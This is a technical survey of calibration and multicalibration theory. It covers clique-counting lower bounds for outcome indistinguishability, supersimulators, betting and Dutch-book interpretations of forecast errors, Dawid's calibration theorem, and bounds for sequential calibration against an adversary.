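The distinguisher for triangles (j = 3) doesn't need the predictor's forecasts, because counting triangles is quick. Nature's outcomes always agree with the true count, so a predictor can pass this distinguisher only if its forecasts about triangles are nearly always right. The distinguisher for 4-cliques can then rely on those forecasts, so the predictor must also be right about 4-cliques. The same argument applies at each size up to k-cliques. Every distinguisher takes about n³ steps, or a billion for 1,000 people, whatever the clique size.

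An outcome is a single bit, so it cannot encode the whole count. Each case therefore includes a random string that selects some of the count's binary digits, and the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. A distinguisher can recover the whole count by varying the string.

The other difficulty is that a passing predictor may still be wrong about a few networks, and a distinguisher might query those. A method that Goldreich and Rothblum published in 2018 solves this by computing the clique count of any network from the counts of a small number of randomly drawn ones, even if just under a quarter of those counts are wrong. The distinguisher repeats the method and takes the majority answer, so errors do not build up along the chain. If the forecasts, rounded to 0 or 1, are right for 94 percent of the cases with one clique size, and the predictor passes the next distinguisher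 with ε = 1/(100k), then the forecasts are also right for at least 94 percent of the cases with the next size.

A predictor that passes every distinguisher can therefore be used, with little extra work, to count the k-cliques in any network. If counting them takes n^(αk) steps for some constant α, the predictor needs nearly as many. Each distinguisher still takes only n³ steps, so no fixed polynomial in that running time and 1/ε would bound the predictor's running time for every k. If the best known counting algorithms are optimal, passing is about as hard as computing p* itself, whereas the lender could pass by forecasting 0.5 for everyone.

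The tolerance in this result is small (0.001 for 10-cliques), so the result does not rule out a small predictor at ε = 0.1. The two bounds also don't match, because the exponent is on the order of 1/ε in the lower bound and 1/ε² in the construction.

Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk scores, such as the scores that American courts use, should at least be able to query the algorithm, because they can then run much stronger tests with the same computing power. The theorem supports this in principle, but its Nature is an artificial world of clique counts, so it doesn't show how much queries would reveal about a real risk score.

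### The assumptions after October 2026

The argument assumes that for some constant α > 0, no randomised algorithm can count k-cliques in substantially fewer than n^(αk) steps. Much of the support for this came from the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which says that solving 3-SAT with m variables takes at least 2^(cm) steps for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves three variables. Complexity theorists had shown that an algorithm for finding k-cliques whose exponent grows more slowly than k would refute the hypothesis. An equally fast algorithm for counting k-cliques would refute a version of the hypothesis about counting the solutions of 3-SAT.

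In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. It takes 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) steps, up to a polynomial factor, and this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts solutions, so it refutes the counting version too. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Theorists had proved that fast clique algorithms would give fast algorithms for 3-SAT. Now that fast 3-SAT algorithms exist, that proof is no longer a reason to doubt that fast clique algorithms exist, but it is not a reason to expect them either.

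The obvious way to apply the new algorithm to cliques doesn't work. A formula needs only about k·log₂ n variables to describe a choice of k people out of n. But each condition that rules out a pair of strangers then involves 2·log₂ n variables, or about 20 for 1,000 people, and OpenAI's algorithm is for conditions of a fixed length.

The October result removes an important support for the clique assumption but does not refute it, and the assumption has other support. Dwork and colleagues cite a conjecture that the k-SUM problem, deciding whether some k numbers in a list of n add up to zero, takes about n^(k/2) steps. If this is true, finding a k-clique also takes about n^(k/2) steps, and counting cliques is at least as hard as finding one. That would be enough for the lower bound, with α close to one half.

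Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under a weaker assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the two classes were equal, a single polynomial would limit the time needed to count cliques of every size, which would contradict the clique assumption. Equality would also make every problem in NP easy. OpenAI's algorithm is far from establishing this, since Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new even for well-known NP problems such as Subset Sum.

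This version replaces clique counting with a PSPACE problem that Trevisan and Vadhan published in 2007, which has the same kind of chain. It shows that for some Nature, no polynomial-time predictor can pass a certain set of polynomial-time distinguishers with oracle access. The assumption is weaker, but Nature's outcomes may take exponential time to compute, whereas the clique counts take only polynomial time for a fixed k. The tolerance must also shrink as the files get longer.

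### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) is named after the predictors mentioned earlier that pass distinguishers much larger than themselves. These predictors come from the code-access construction, although the distinguishers they pass have no access to the predictor.

Suppose we want a predictor that passes every distinguisher up to the square of its own size. In each round, the loop tests the current draft against all distinguishers up to the square of the draft's size. If one succeeds, the loop uses it to correct the draft, which grows to roughly the square of its old size. But at most 1/(3ε²) rounds can end in a correction, so some draft eventually passes.

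In general, for files of n bits, any power k and any tolerance ε, there is a size s between n and

n^(k^O(1/ε²))

such that some predictor of size at most s passes every distinguisher of size up to sᵏ. The value of s depends on Nature, but the range does not.

This seems to contradict earlier results. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan showed in 2009 that for any given size of predictor, there is some Nature that a distinguisher only slightly larger can tell apart from every predictor of that size. Suppose, for example, that Nature's rule takes 100 million gates to compute, and that no circuit of up to a million gates can predict its outcomes noticeably better than chance. A distinguisher that computes the rule and compares the result with the outcome can then tell every million-gate predictor apart from Nature.

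However, other sizes work for the same Nature. A predictor of 1,000 gates that gives everyone 0.5 passes all distinguishers of up to a million gates, the square of its size. A predictor of 100 million gates can compute the rule itself and pass every distinguisher. Dwork and Tankala look for a good size after Nature is given, while in the 2009 argument the size is fixed before the bad Nature is chosen. The black-box limit from the previous section doesn't rule out a supersimulator either, because it limits calls to the distinguishers that the predictor has to pass, and a supersimulator is built from smaller ones from earlier rounds.

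The drawback is that s can be huge and nobody can choose it exactly. One can set a minimum, but how far above it the loop stops depends on Nature. For k = 2 and ε = 0.3, at most three rounds can fail, so s is at most about n⁸. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give n^(10³⁰⁰) as the top of the range. A complete table would be smaller than that unless the files have over 10³⁰³ bits.

The same reasoning explains a 2024 result about neural networks that Dwork and Tankala mention. The network of a given size with the lowest squared error is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. If it isn't multicalibrated at some size, a slightly larger network would have substantially lower squared error, and the error can drop that much only a few times as the size increases.

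In the current version of their work, Dwork and Tankala show that distinguishers with room for a copy of the predictor and some extra gates can compute its forecasts themselves, without being given access to it. A predictor that passes these distinguishers is calibrated, after rounding. If they also have room for one of the original tests, the predictor is multicalibrated, and if they have room for q copies of the predictor, it passes distinguishers that make q queries to it. The lower bound for cliques still applies, because the loop may not stop until the predictor is large enough to count cliques.

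For some purposes it doesn't matter that the size depends on Nature. One example is the problem of telling which of two sources produced k samples. Dwork and Tankala replace each source with a stand-in that looks the same to observers of limited size. An observer with unlimited computing power does about as well on the stand-ins as a limited observer does on the originals, so a question about computation becomes an easier one about probability. If the stand-ins come from a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor, the upper and lower bounds on a limited observer's success apply to observers whose sizes differ by a factor of about k/ε². If they come from a supersimulator, both bounds apply to observers of the same size.

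### Dividing the cases by forecast

A multicalibrated predictor divides the cases into pieces by forecast, and within each piece the tests cannot reliably distinguish Nature's outcomes from tosses of a single biased coin. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) uses these pieces to strengthen several well-known theorems in complexity theory.

Impagliazzo's *hardcore lemma* from 1995 applies to any function that every small circuit gets wrong on at least a fraction δ of cases. In its strongest form, the lemma guarantees a set, containing a fraction 2δ of all cases, on which small circuits do hardly better than guessing. Casacuberta and colleagues obtain sets like this without assuming that the function is hard. Take a piece of 1,000 cases with a forecast of 0.2, of which 200 are positive. The tests can hardly tell the positive cases from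 the negative ones, so they do hardly better than guessing on a set of 400 made up of the 200 positive cases and 200 randomly chosen negative ones. Every sufficiently large piece contains such a set, with twice as many cases as the piece has of the rarer outcome.

Reingold and colleagues divided the cases in a similar way in 2008, but the size of the circuit that assigned cases to pieces was exponential in 1/ε, whereas multicalibration makes it polynomial. This matters because complexity theorists often let ε shrink as the inputs get longer. With ε = 1/n, an exponential circuit would be about as large as a table of all n-bit inputs. Casacuberta and colleagues put the number of calls to the tests at O(1/ε²), but Dwork and Tankala noted in 2025 that all known constructions of multicalibrated predictors need a higher power of 1/ε, such as 1/ε⁴ for one common definition.

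## How a failed calibration test becomes a winning bet

Suppose an agent buys and sells one-dollar tickets on every case at the price p(x) that its predictor gives. A bettor looks at the case and the price and chooses a number of tickets to buy, b(x, p(x)), which is negative if the bettor sells. A ticket costs p(x) and pays y, so the bettor's average profit per case is

E[b(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x))]

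Every multicalibration test checks whether E[c(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))] is close to zero, where c marks the members of a group and w weights each forecast. If we read c · w as a number of tickets, every failed test corresponds to a bet that wins on average. In the example of 1,000 people with a forecast of 0.5, a group of 200 contained 160 positives. A bettor who buys one ticket on each member of the group pays $100 and collects $160. The $60 profit is 6 cents per person in the population, which matches the measured error of 0.06. If the forecasts for a group are too high, the bettor sells tickets instead.

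The standard the prices must meet depends on what the bettor may use to set the stake. If the stake depends only on the forecast, the agent avoids losses on average exactly when the predictor is calibrated. If the stake depends only on membership in a group from the test class, the standard is multiaccuracy. If the stake depends on both the forecast and group membership, the standard is multicalibration.

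A distinguisher A also corresponds to a bettor, who buys A(x,1) − A(x,0) tickets in each case. The size of the bettor's average gain or loss equals the distinguisher's advantage, |E[(p*(x) − p(x)) · (A(x,1) − A(x,0))]|. The bettor buys a ticket when A outputs 1 only for a positive outcome, sells one when A outputs 1 only for a negative outcome, and otherwise does not trade. Conversely, a bettor who buys b tickets, where b is between −1 and 1 and a negative b means selling, corresponds to a distinguisher that outputs 1 with probability (1 + b)/2 on a positive outcome and (1 − b)/2 on a negative one. Outcome indistinguishability with tolerance ε therefore means that no bettor in the corresponding class wins more than ε per case on average.

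Bettors can profit from forecasting errors that do other people no harm. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who predicts a 0.4 chance of rain on half of the days and 0.6 on the others, when the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. If a ticket pays $1 when it rains, a bettor who sells tickets at 40 cents on the first group of days and buys them at 60 cents on the second makes an average of 20 cents per ticket. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices.

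### Insurance against bad forecasts

Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, use bets like these as insurance. Alice is deciding whether to use a medical product. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. A forecasting service gives it a 50 percent chance of working for her, so she expects to gain $4, but she cannot check a probability that concerns only one person. She therefore sells the service 12 tickets on "it works" at 50 cents each. If the product works, she gains $10 and loses $6 on the tickets. If it fails, she loses $2 and makes $6 on the tickets. Either way she ends up with the $4 she expected. The number of tickets equals the difference in dollars between her two payoffs, and the same method works for any decision and any forecast.

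The service now bears the risk. If the product's true chance of working is 10 percent, the service loses $4.80 on average. It can afford such errors if they cancel out across all its customers.

The service can protect itself by charging a fee of c per ticket, so that it sells at p + c and buys at p − c. A forecaster who knows only that the true probability lies between p − c and p + c would offer the same terms. For example, someone who puts the chance of heads between 40 and 60 percent should be willing to buy ten tickets on heads at 40 cents each, winning $6 if the coin lands heads and losing $4 if it lands tails.

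Some bettors trade only on members of one group in the test class and choose their stakes by the forecast alone. Zhao and Ermon prove that if no such bettor profits on average after the fee c, the predictor is multicalibrated up to c. If the fraction of positive outcomes among a group's members with forecast v is v + d, a bettor who buys one ticket on each of them makes d − c per ticket on average, so d cannot exceed c. If the fraction is below v, the same argument applies to a bettor who sells. The converse also holds, because if every such gap is at most c, the fee covers the agent's average loss on every ticket. In the example with 1,000 people, the fee would have to be at least 30 cents. This guarantee is stricter than the original definition of multicalibration because it applies to every forecast value, however few people receive it.

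Zhao and Ermon tested the scheme in a simulation of flight delays, using one large airline's 2015 records. A passenger names an amount to receive if the flight is late, and the airline quotes what the passenger will pay if it is on time. With a forecast of 0.2 and a fee of 0.05, a passenger who wants $300 after a delay would pay $100 if the flight is on time. Some of the simulated passengers assumed the worst about delays, and the insurance made them more willing to fly. The airline could then raise its ticket price, and both its revenue and the combined benefit to airline and passengers increased.

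The guarantee covers only the bettors in the class. If Alice already knows the product won't work for her, she can sell the same 12 tickets and make $6 without using it.

### Losing on average and losing for certain

A Dutch book wins in every world, but the bets above only have to win on average, so an agent can be safe from Dutch books and still lose badly. For example, an agent might price heads at 90 cents and tails at 10 cents on every toss of a fair coin. These prices are coherent because they add up to a dollar. But a bettor who sells the agent a ticket on heads makes 90 − 50 = 40 cents per toss on average. Over 100 tosses, the bettor collects $90 and loses money only if more than 90 tosses land heads, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is still not a Dutch book, because 100 heads in a row is logically possible.

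The two standards average profit over different probabilities. Every bet at the agent's prices has an average profit of zero under the agent's own probabilities, but the bettor's average profit under Nature's probabilities is E[b · (p* − p)], which can be large.

Calibrated prices can also be open to a Dutch book, but only if there are at least two prices for related claims. If an agent prices an outcome at p(x) and its opposite at 1 − p(x), the prices always add up to a dollar, so a single predictor is coherent about one outcome. Prices for many cases are also coherent, as long as every combination of their outcomes is possible.

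Suppose a company sells rain tickets at two counters, one using Ann's forecasts and the other using Ben's. Both forecasters are calibrated. When the barometer is falling, a bettor can buy a ticket at Ann's counter for 60 cents and sell one at Ben's for 80. When it is rising, the bettor can buy at Ben's for 40 cents and sell at Ann's for 60. The company loses 20 cents every day, whether or not it rains.

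This bettor has to compare the two prices each morning. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers weaker bettors, whose trade with each predictor depends only on that predictor's price. In half of the cases in its example, one predictor gives an investment a 10 percent chance of doubling, and in the other half it gives 70 percent. Another predictor always gives 50 percent. The first predictor's forecasts average 40 percent, so the two cannot both be calibrated. A bettor who always buys from the first and sells to the second gains 40 cents in half of the cases and loses 20 cents in the rest, for an average gain of 10 cents, whatever happens to the investments.

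Drawing on earlier results in economics, Kong and colleagues show that such a bettor can guarantee an average profit exactly when no pattern of outcomes would make both predictors calibrated. If each payment is at most a dollar, the largest guaranteed profit is between one and two times the smallest total calibration error that the predictors could have. Ann and Ben are both calibrated on the actual weather, so this kind of bettor can't guarantee a profit from them.

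### The well-calibrated Bayesian

A coherent forecaster never expects to lose heavily on average, though it can happen. Dawid proved this in 1982 for a forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Someone chooses a set of test days, such as all days that follow a wet day or all days with a forecast near 0.3, and decides whether to include each day before anyone knows its outcome. If the set is infinite, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast and the fraction of wet days in the set will shrink to zero.

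The proof treats each test day as a bet on one ticket at the forecaster's own price. The profit on the nth test day, divided by n, has mean zero under the forecaster's probabilities, given everything that happened before, and its variance is at most 1/(4n²). These variances have a finite sum, so the running total of the divided profits converges by a standard theorem about fair games. The average profit per test day therefore goes to zero.

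Dawid thought that this result cast doubt on coherence as a standard. A forecaster who considers coin tosses independent and prices heads at 0.9 will keep that price even after seeing only 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Moving the price towards one half would be incoherent, because the original probabilities already fixed the response to every possible record. Real forecasters know that they may be miscalibrated, yet coherence requires them to give that possibility a probability of zero. Dawid advises treating one's own probabilities like a statistical model and replacing them if they clearly fail, although doing so is incoherent.

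Even a forecaster who learns from experience can fail simple tests. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others. After r wet days out of n, the forecaster predicts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). If wet and dry days alternate, the forecast approaches one half and is calibrated overall. But it never rains on the day after a wet day, so a bettor who sells tickets on those days makes about 50 cents per ticket.

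In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane regarded coherence as a mild requirement of consistency and found nothing unreasonable in the theorem. He also pointed out that no one could write down the probability distribution the theorem assumes, since it would have to include a response to every future observation and scientific discovery.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used the theorem to criticise calibration. If all coherent forecasters are almost sure that they will be calibrated in the long run, long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, aiming for calibration encourages forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gave a 0.7 chance of rain on ten days, and it rained on only five. If the forecaster is now nearly sure of rain, announcing 0.7 again will improve the record.

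Seidenfeld's first point holds for forecasters who judge themselves by their own probabilities. But an outside bettor has no reason to use those probabilities, and makes an average of 40 cents a toss from the agent who prices heads at 0.9, however confident the agent is. The second point is harder to answer, since a good calibration record doesn't show that the forecasts were honest or informative.

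The forecaster's certainty also depends on seeing the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes need not expect to be calibrated. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a forecaster must price 100 tosses without seeing any of them. The sensible price for heads is 0.5 each time, although the forecaster is certain that the frequency of heads will be 0 or 1. Another reply, *The calibration question* (1984), proposed a definition under which every coherent opinion is well calibrated, so calibration in that sense cannot be used to detect the mistake of pricing fair tosses at 0.9.

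Dawid had left open whether some coherent distribution could be adjusted to its own record so that it ended up calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) shows that calibration is rare in a topological sense, as rational numbers are among the reals. This is compatible with Dawid's theorem because a topologically rare set can still have probability 1. For a fair coin, one such set is the sequences in which the long-run frequency of heads is one half.

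### How tests limit Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together make money in every world, so at least one of them must make money on average. A test based on that bet will detect an error. Passing the tests therefore limits how often a bettor can find a Dutch book.

The following bound is a short derivation from this idea rather than a published theorem. Let one predictor price an event at p(x) and another price its opposite at q(x), and let the tests receive both prices. Let S be a set of cases in which the two prices add up to at least 1 + δ. A small circuit can recognise such cases by adding two numbers, so we can include S in the test class. Write 1_S for the function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. If each predictor's error on S is at most α, measured as a share of the whole population, then

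E[1_S · (p(x) − y)] ≤ α

E[1_S · (q(x) − (1 − y))] ≤ α

Adding these cancels the outcomes:

E[1_S · (p(x) + q(x) − 1)] ≤ 2α

On S, the quantity p(x) + q(x) − 1 is at least δ, so the left-hand side is at least δ · Pr[S]. Therefore

Pr[S] ≤ 2α/δ

With α = 0.005 and δ = 0.1, the prices can add up to $1.10 or more in at most 10 percent of cases, and to $1.50 or more in at most 2 percent. The same argument applies to prices that add up to too little, with a bettor who buys both tickets instead of selling them.

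A bettor who sells both tickets whenever the case is in S makes a guaranteed profit of E[1_S · (p(x) + q(x) − 1)] per case in the population. With α = 0.005, this profit is at most one cent per case. No better bound is possible in general, because both predictors may be too high by δ/2 on S. The bound also allows a few cases to be extremely incoherent, such as one where both tickets are priced at a dollar.

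*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves a closely related result. Pricing the opposite of an event at q amounts to pricing the event at 1 − q, so two clashing prices are a disagreement between two predictors about the same event. Suppose the predictors differ by more than 0.1 on a fifth of the cases. One of them is higher on at least half of those cases. The cases where it is higher make up at least a tenth of the population, and the two average forecasts on them differ by more than 0.1, so at least one average is more than 0.05 away from the event's actual frequency in that group.

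Data on this group then show which predictor to correct. Roth and colleagues correct it as in the audit-and-correct algorithm and repeat until the two predictors agree almost everywhere. For the company with two counters, a test that uses both prices shows that it rains on four out of five days when Ann's price is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.8. Raising Ann's price to 0.8 on those days removes the disagreement. Two predictors that agree can still be wrong, since both can miss the same pattern.

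The bound extends to books on k claims. Suppose that in every case in S, a bettor has a book with at most one ticket on each claim and a guaranteed profit of at least δ. If each of the k bets, taken alone, wins at most α per case in the population, the whole book wins at most kα. So

Pr[S] ≤ kα/δ

In the three-switch example, a bettor who sells all three tickets at 80 cents is sure to make 40 cents. With α = 0.005, prices like these can occur in at most 3.75 percent of cases. Longer books require stricter tests, so for a book on 100 claims with δ = 0.1, α must be 0.0001 to get the 10 percent limit.

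The tests must also be able to compute the bettor's trades, which means taking the prices of all k claims as input and calculating how many tickets to trade on each. For two claims this takes one addition, but for many claims, finding a Dutch book can be as hard as the satisfiability problem. The bound therefore covers only Dutch books that the test class can compute.

### A Dutch book hidden by encryption

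Encryption can hide the connection between two prices, even when the book contains only two claims. Suppose an archive stores a large number of secret bits, half of them 1. Each bit has a plaintext evidence file. Half of the files point to 1 and half to 0, and the evidence is right 90 percent of the time. The archive also keeps an encrypted copy of each bit, made with fresh randomness, and stores the copies in random order. An agent without the key prices a ticket on "this bit is 1" at 0.9 or 0.1 when given a file, depending on the evidence, and at 0.5 when given only an encrypted copy.

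Both sets of prices are calibrated. Ones make up 90% of the bits priced at 0.9, 10% of those priced at 0.1 and 50% of those priced at 0.5. An efficient test given only the encrypted copies can't find a large group of them with noticeably more ones than zeros, because doing so would break the encryption.

Suppose a clerk has no key and doesn't know any of the bits, but has a list that shows which encrypted copy belongs to which file. When a file's price is 0.9, the clerk buys a ticket on the matching copy for 50 cents and sells the agent a ticket on the file for 90 cents. Both tickets depend on the same bit, so their payouts cancel, and the clerk makes 40 cents whether the bit is 0 or 1. When a file's price is 0.1, the clerk buys a ticket on the file and sells one on the copy, which also guarantees 40 cents.

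The bound doesn't prevent this, because an efficient test can't determine which two prices belong together. An encrypted copy depends only on the bit and on randomness unrelated to the file, so matching copies to files noticeably better than chance would reveal something about the encrypted bits. The two sets of prices offer no arbitrage under the criterion of Kong and colleagues, which doesn't allow bettors to choose a trade by comparing both prices.

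If the agent had the clerk's list, it could give each copy the price of its file. Without the list, it has no good way to avoid the loss. A fee of 20 cents per ticket would stop the clerk, who would then buy and sell at 70 cents. But the agent would be charging $1.10 for a ticket that pays at most a dollar. The agent could instead price every file at 0.5. Its prices would then be coherent, but anyone who read the files could win 40 cents a ticket on average.

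## Forecasting in sequence against an adversary

When all cases come from one fixed population, a predictor that passes its tests on a large sample will probably pass them on new cases. A weather forecaster can't rely on this, because the climate may change. In markets, the outcomes may respond to the forecasts. The sequential setting therefore assumes nothing about how outcomes arise. Each day, the forecaster sees the context x, such as a barometer reading, and announces a probability p of rain. Nature chooses the outcome y, which may depend on everything that has happened before.

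For each forecast value v, the number of wet days among the days with that forecast may differ from the number the forecasts implied. The *calibration error* over T days is the sum of the absolute differences over all values of v. If the forecast was 0.3 on 100 days and it rained on 40 of them, those days contribute 10 to the error. The forecaster wants the total error to grow more slowly than T, so that the average error per day shrinks to zero.

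### A Nature that defeats every deterministic forecaster

Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every day with a forecast of 0.3 is then wet, which adds 0.7 to the error, and every day with a forecast of 0.6 is dry, which adds 0.6. No forecast adds less than 0.5, so the total after T days is at least T/2. Nature can follow this rule against any deterministic method, because it can compute the forecast in advance from the past record and the day's context. So no deterministic forecaster is calibrated against every Nature, as Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985.

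### Random forecasts

Foster and Vohra solved this problem in 1998 by having the forecaster draw each forecast at random. Nature may know the probabilities of the draw but must choose the weather without knowing the result.

Suppose the forecaster gives the chance of rain in multiples of 0.1. So far, the days with forecast 0.4 have included three more wet days than the forecast implied, and those with forecast 0.5 have included three fewer. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.5. If it rains, a forecast of 0.4 increases the total error by 0.6 and a forecast of 0.5 reduces it by 0.5, so the error grows by 0.05 on average. If it stays dry, a forecast of 0.4 reduces the error by 0.4 and a forecast of 0.5 increases it by 0.5, so the average growth is again 0.05. Nature therefore can't do better by choosing one outcome over the other, and a finer grid makes the growth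 smaller.

The forecaster can always find a neighbouring pair like this or a value whose record is exactly right. Days with a forecast of 0 can't include fewer wet days than the forecast implied, and days with a forecast of 1 can't include more. So if no record is exactly right, the records must switch from too many wet days to too few between two neighbouring values.

Announcing the average, 0.45, instead of tossing the coin would not work. Mannor and Stoltz (2010) point out in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* that this would again be a deterministic rule. Nature could make it rain on every day with a forecast of 0.45, and errors at other forecast values would not offset this.

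Another proof, by Hart, also bounds the error. If Nature had to reveal each day's true chance of rain before the forecast, the forecaster could round it to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Rounding contributes at most T/m to the error. Chance adds further error. If the forecaster uses a value T/m times, the number of wet days on those occasions differs from its expected value by about √(T/m), and over m such values these differences add up to about √(mT). With a million days and m = 100, both amounts are about 10,000. In general, the best choice of m is about T^(1/3), which gives an error of about T^(2/3). By the minimax theorem, some random strategy does equally well without knowing Nature's chances.

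### Tests that vary continuously with the forecast

The other solution is to weaken the tests. Ordinary calibration treats 0.499 and 0.501 as unrelated forecasts. *Smooth calibration* gives each forecast p a weight f(p) between −1 and 1, and two weights can differ by no more than their forecasts do. The smooth error is the largest total of f(p)·(y − p) that any such f can produce. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 while Nature makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Each pair of days adds about 1 to the ordinary calibration error but only about 0.001 to the smooth error, because the two forecasts have nearly the same weight and their errors nearly cancel.

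A deterministic forecaster can pass such tests. Suppose a bettor will buy b(p) tickets at price p, each paying one dollar if it rains, where b is a continuous function that the forecaster knows. If b is positive at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and the bettor can't profit because each ticket costs as much as it can pay. If b is negative at every price, the forecaster announces 0. Otherwise, because b is continuous, it is zero at some price, and the forecaster announces that price, so the bettor doesn't trade. There may be no such price if the bettor switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5. The logical induction criterion imposes a similar continuity condition on its traders. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) derives both kinds of result, for random forecasts and for continuous tests, from one argument about offsetting errors.

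Smooth calibration is also easier to achieve. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave an explicit deterministic method whose forecasts over T days can be made perfectly calibrated by moving them a total of at most 2√T + 1. Over 10,000 days that is 201, or about 0.02 a day. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) proved that no method can improve on the √T growth rate.

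A Nature that tosses fair coins is not enough to prove this, because a forecaster can adjust the forecasts slightly to bring the running total of errors back towards zero. Ji and Gu's Nature makes rain more likely whenever there have been more wet days than the forecasts implied, so the forecaster must announce a still higher probability of rain to correct the total. The high forecasts end up too high and the low ones too low, which a smooth test can detect. If the forecaster instead lets the total reach √T/3, Nature repeats the same weather for the rest of the sequence so that the total can never shrink.

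### Calibration on many groups of days

*Online multicalibration* requires a small calibration error on every group of days in a test class, such as the days when the barometer is falling. The class may also contain groups that depend on the forecast, such as the days when the forecast is higher than the previous day's.

Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, trace the idea behind multicalibration to a 1985 proposal by Dawid that forecasts be calibrated on every subsequence of days that a computer program could select. Dawid showed that any two computable methods that achieve this on the same outcomes must eventually agree. In 2003, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a random forecaster can be calibrated on all computable subsequences at once, whatever outcomes Nature chooses, even if the selection depends on the forecasts.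 Their proof shows that such a forecaster exists but not how to compute its forecasts. The best of the practical methods developed since then have errors that grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups.

### How small the error can be

*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) improved the T^(2/3) bound for ordinary calibration, which had stood for 26 years. Its forecaster sometimes announces, by design, a probability that differs from the true one. Suppose it has rained too often on days with forecast 0.4, and today's true chance of rain is 0.3. Announcing 0.4 today is wrong, but on average it reduces the accumulated error at 0.4. The paper turns the problem of arranging such cancellations into a game in which two players place and erase plus and minus signs on a row of cells. A good strategy for the player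 who wants few signs to survive yields a good forecaster.

Their bound was T^(2/3 − ε) for some tiny unspecified ε. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) reached an explicit exponent of about 0.66294. Both results use the minimax theorem and so don't provide an efficient method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method, but it takes on the order of T^3.5 steps, or 10²¹ for a million forecasts.

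Multicalibration doesn't allow the same improvement. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, from January 2026, describes a Nature that tells the forecaster each day's true chance of rain, which cycles through about T^(1/3) values between 1/4 and 3/4. The test class has only three groups:

- days when the forecast is well above the true chance;
- days when the forecast is well below it;
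- days when the forecast is close to it.

A forecaster who is often dishonest builds up a large error in one of the first two groups, because all the errors there point in the same direction. An honest forecaster can't cancel the errors that arise by chance. With a million days and 100 values, each value comes up 10,000 times and its count of wet days is typically off by about 40, so the errors add up to nearly 4,000. With T days and T^(1/3) values, the total grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

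These groups depend on the forecast. If the number of groups is fixed and they depend only on the context, multicalibration is no harder than calibration, up to a constant factor. For example, three groups divide the days into at most eight types, and the forecaster can run a separate calibrated method for each type. But the T^(2/3) bound holds again, up to logarithmic factors, for a suitable collection of about (log T)³ context-only groups.

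| Standard | Error of the best known method | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration | T^0.5 | T^0.5 |
| Calibration | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of context-only groups | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| Multicalibration, three groups that depend on the forecast | T^0.667 | T^0.667 |
| Multicalibration, about (log T)³ context-only groups | T^0.667 | T^0.667 |

Calibration and multicalibration are therefore different problems in the long run, but the proven difference is tiny. Ignoring constants, the best known calibration error is only 5 percent below T^(2/3) at a million forecasts, and it would not fall to half of T^(2/3) until about 10⁸¹ forecasts. If a method matched the proven lower bound for calibration, the gap at a million forecasts would be a factor of about five.

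The T^(2/3) rate also describes the worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that starts with one forecast value and moves to a finer grid only where it has made many forecasts. If there are no groups and the chance of rain is constant within each of J periods, the method's error is about √(JT), up to logarithmic factors. For four periods and a million days, √(JT) is 2,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

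### Multicalibration as regret minimisation

A gambler's *regret* is the amount by which the best single strategy in some class would have beaten the gambler's actual winnings. Many algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, whatever happens. Farina and Perdomo show how to turn any of them into a multicalibrated forecaster. The class of strategies is the test class, where each test h is a rule for how many tickets to buy given the context and the forecast. Each day:

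1. The regret-minimising algorithm looks at past results and picks a bet h.
2. The forecaster, who knows h, finds a distribution of forecasts at which h doesn't make money on average, whether it rains or not.
3. Nature chooses the outcome, and the algorithm learns how every bet would have done.

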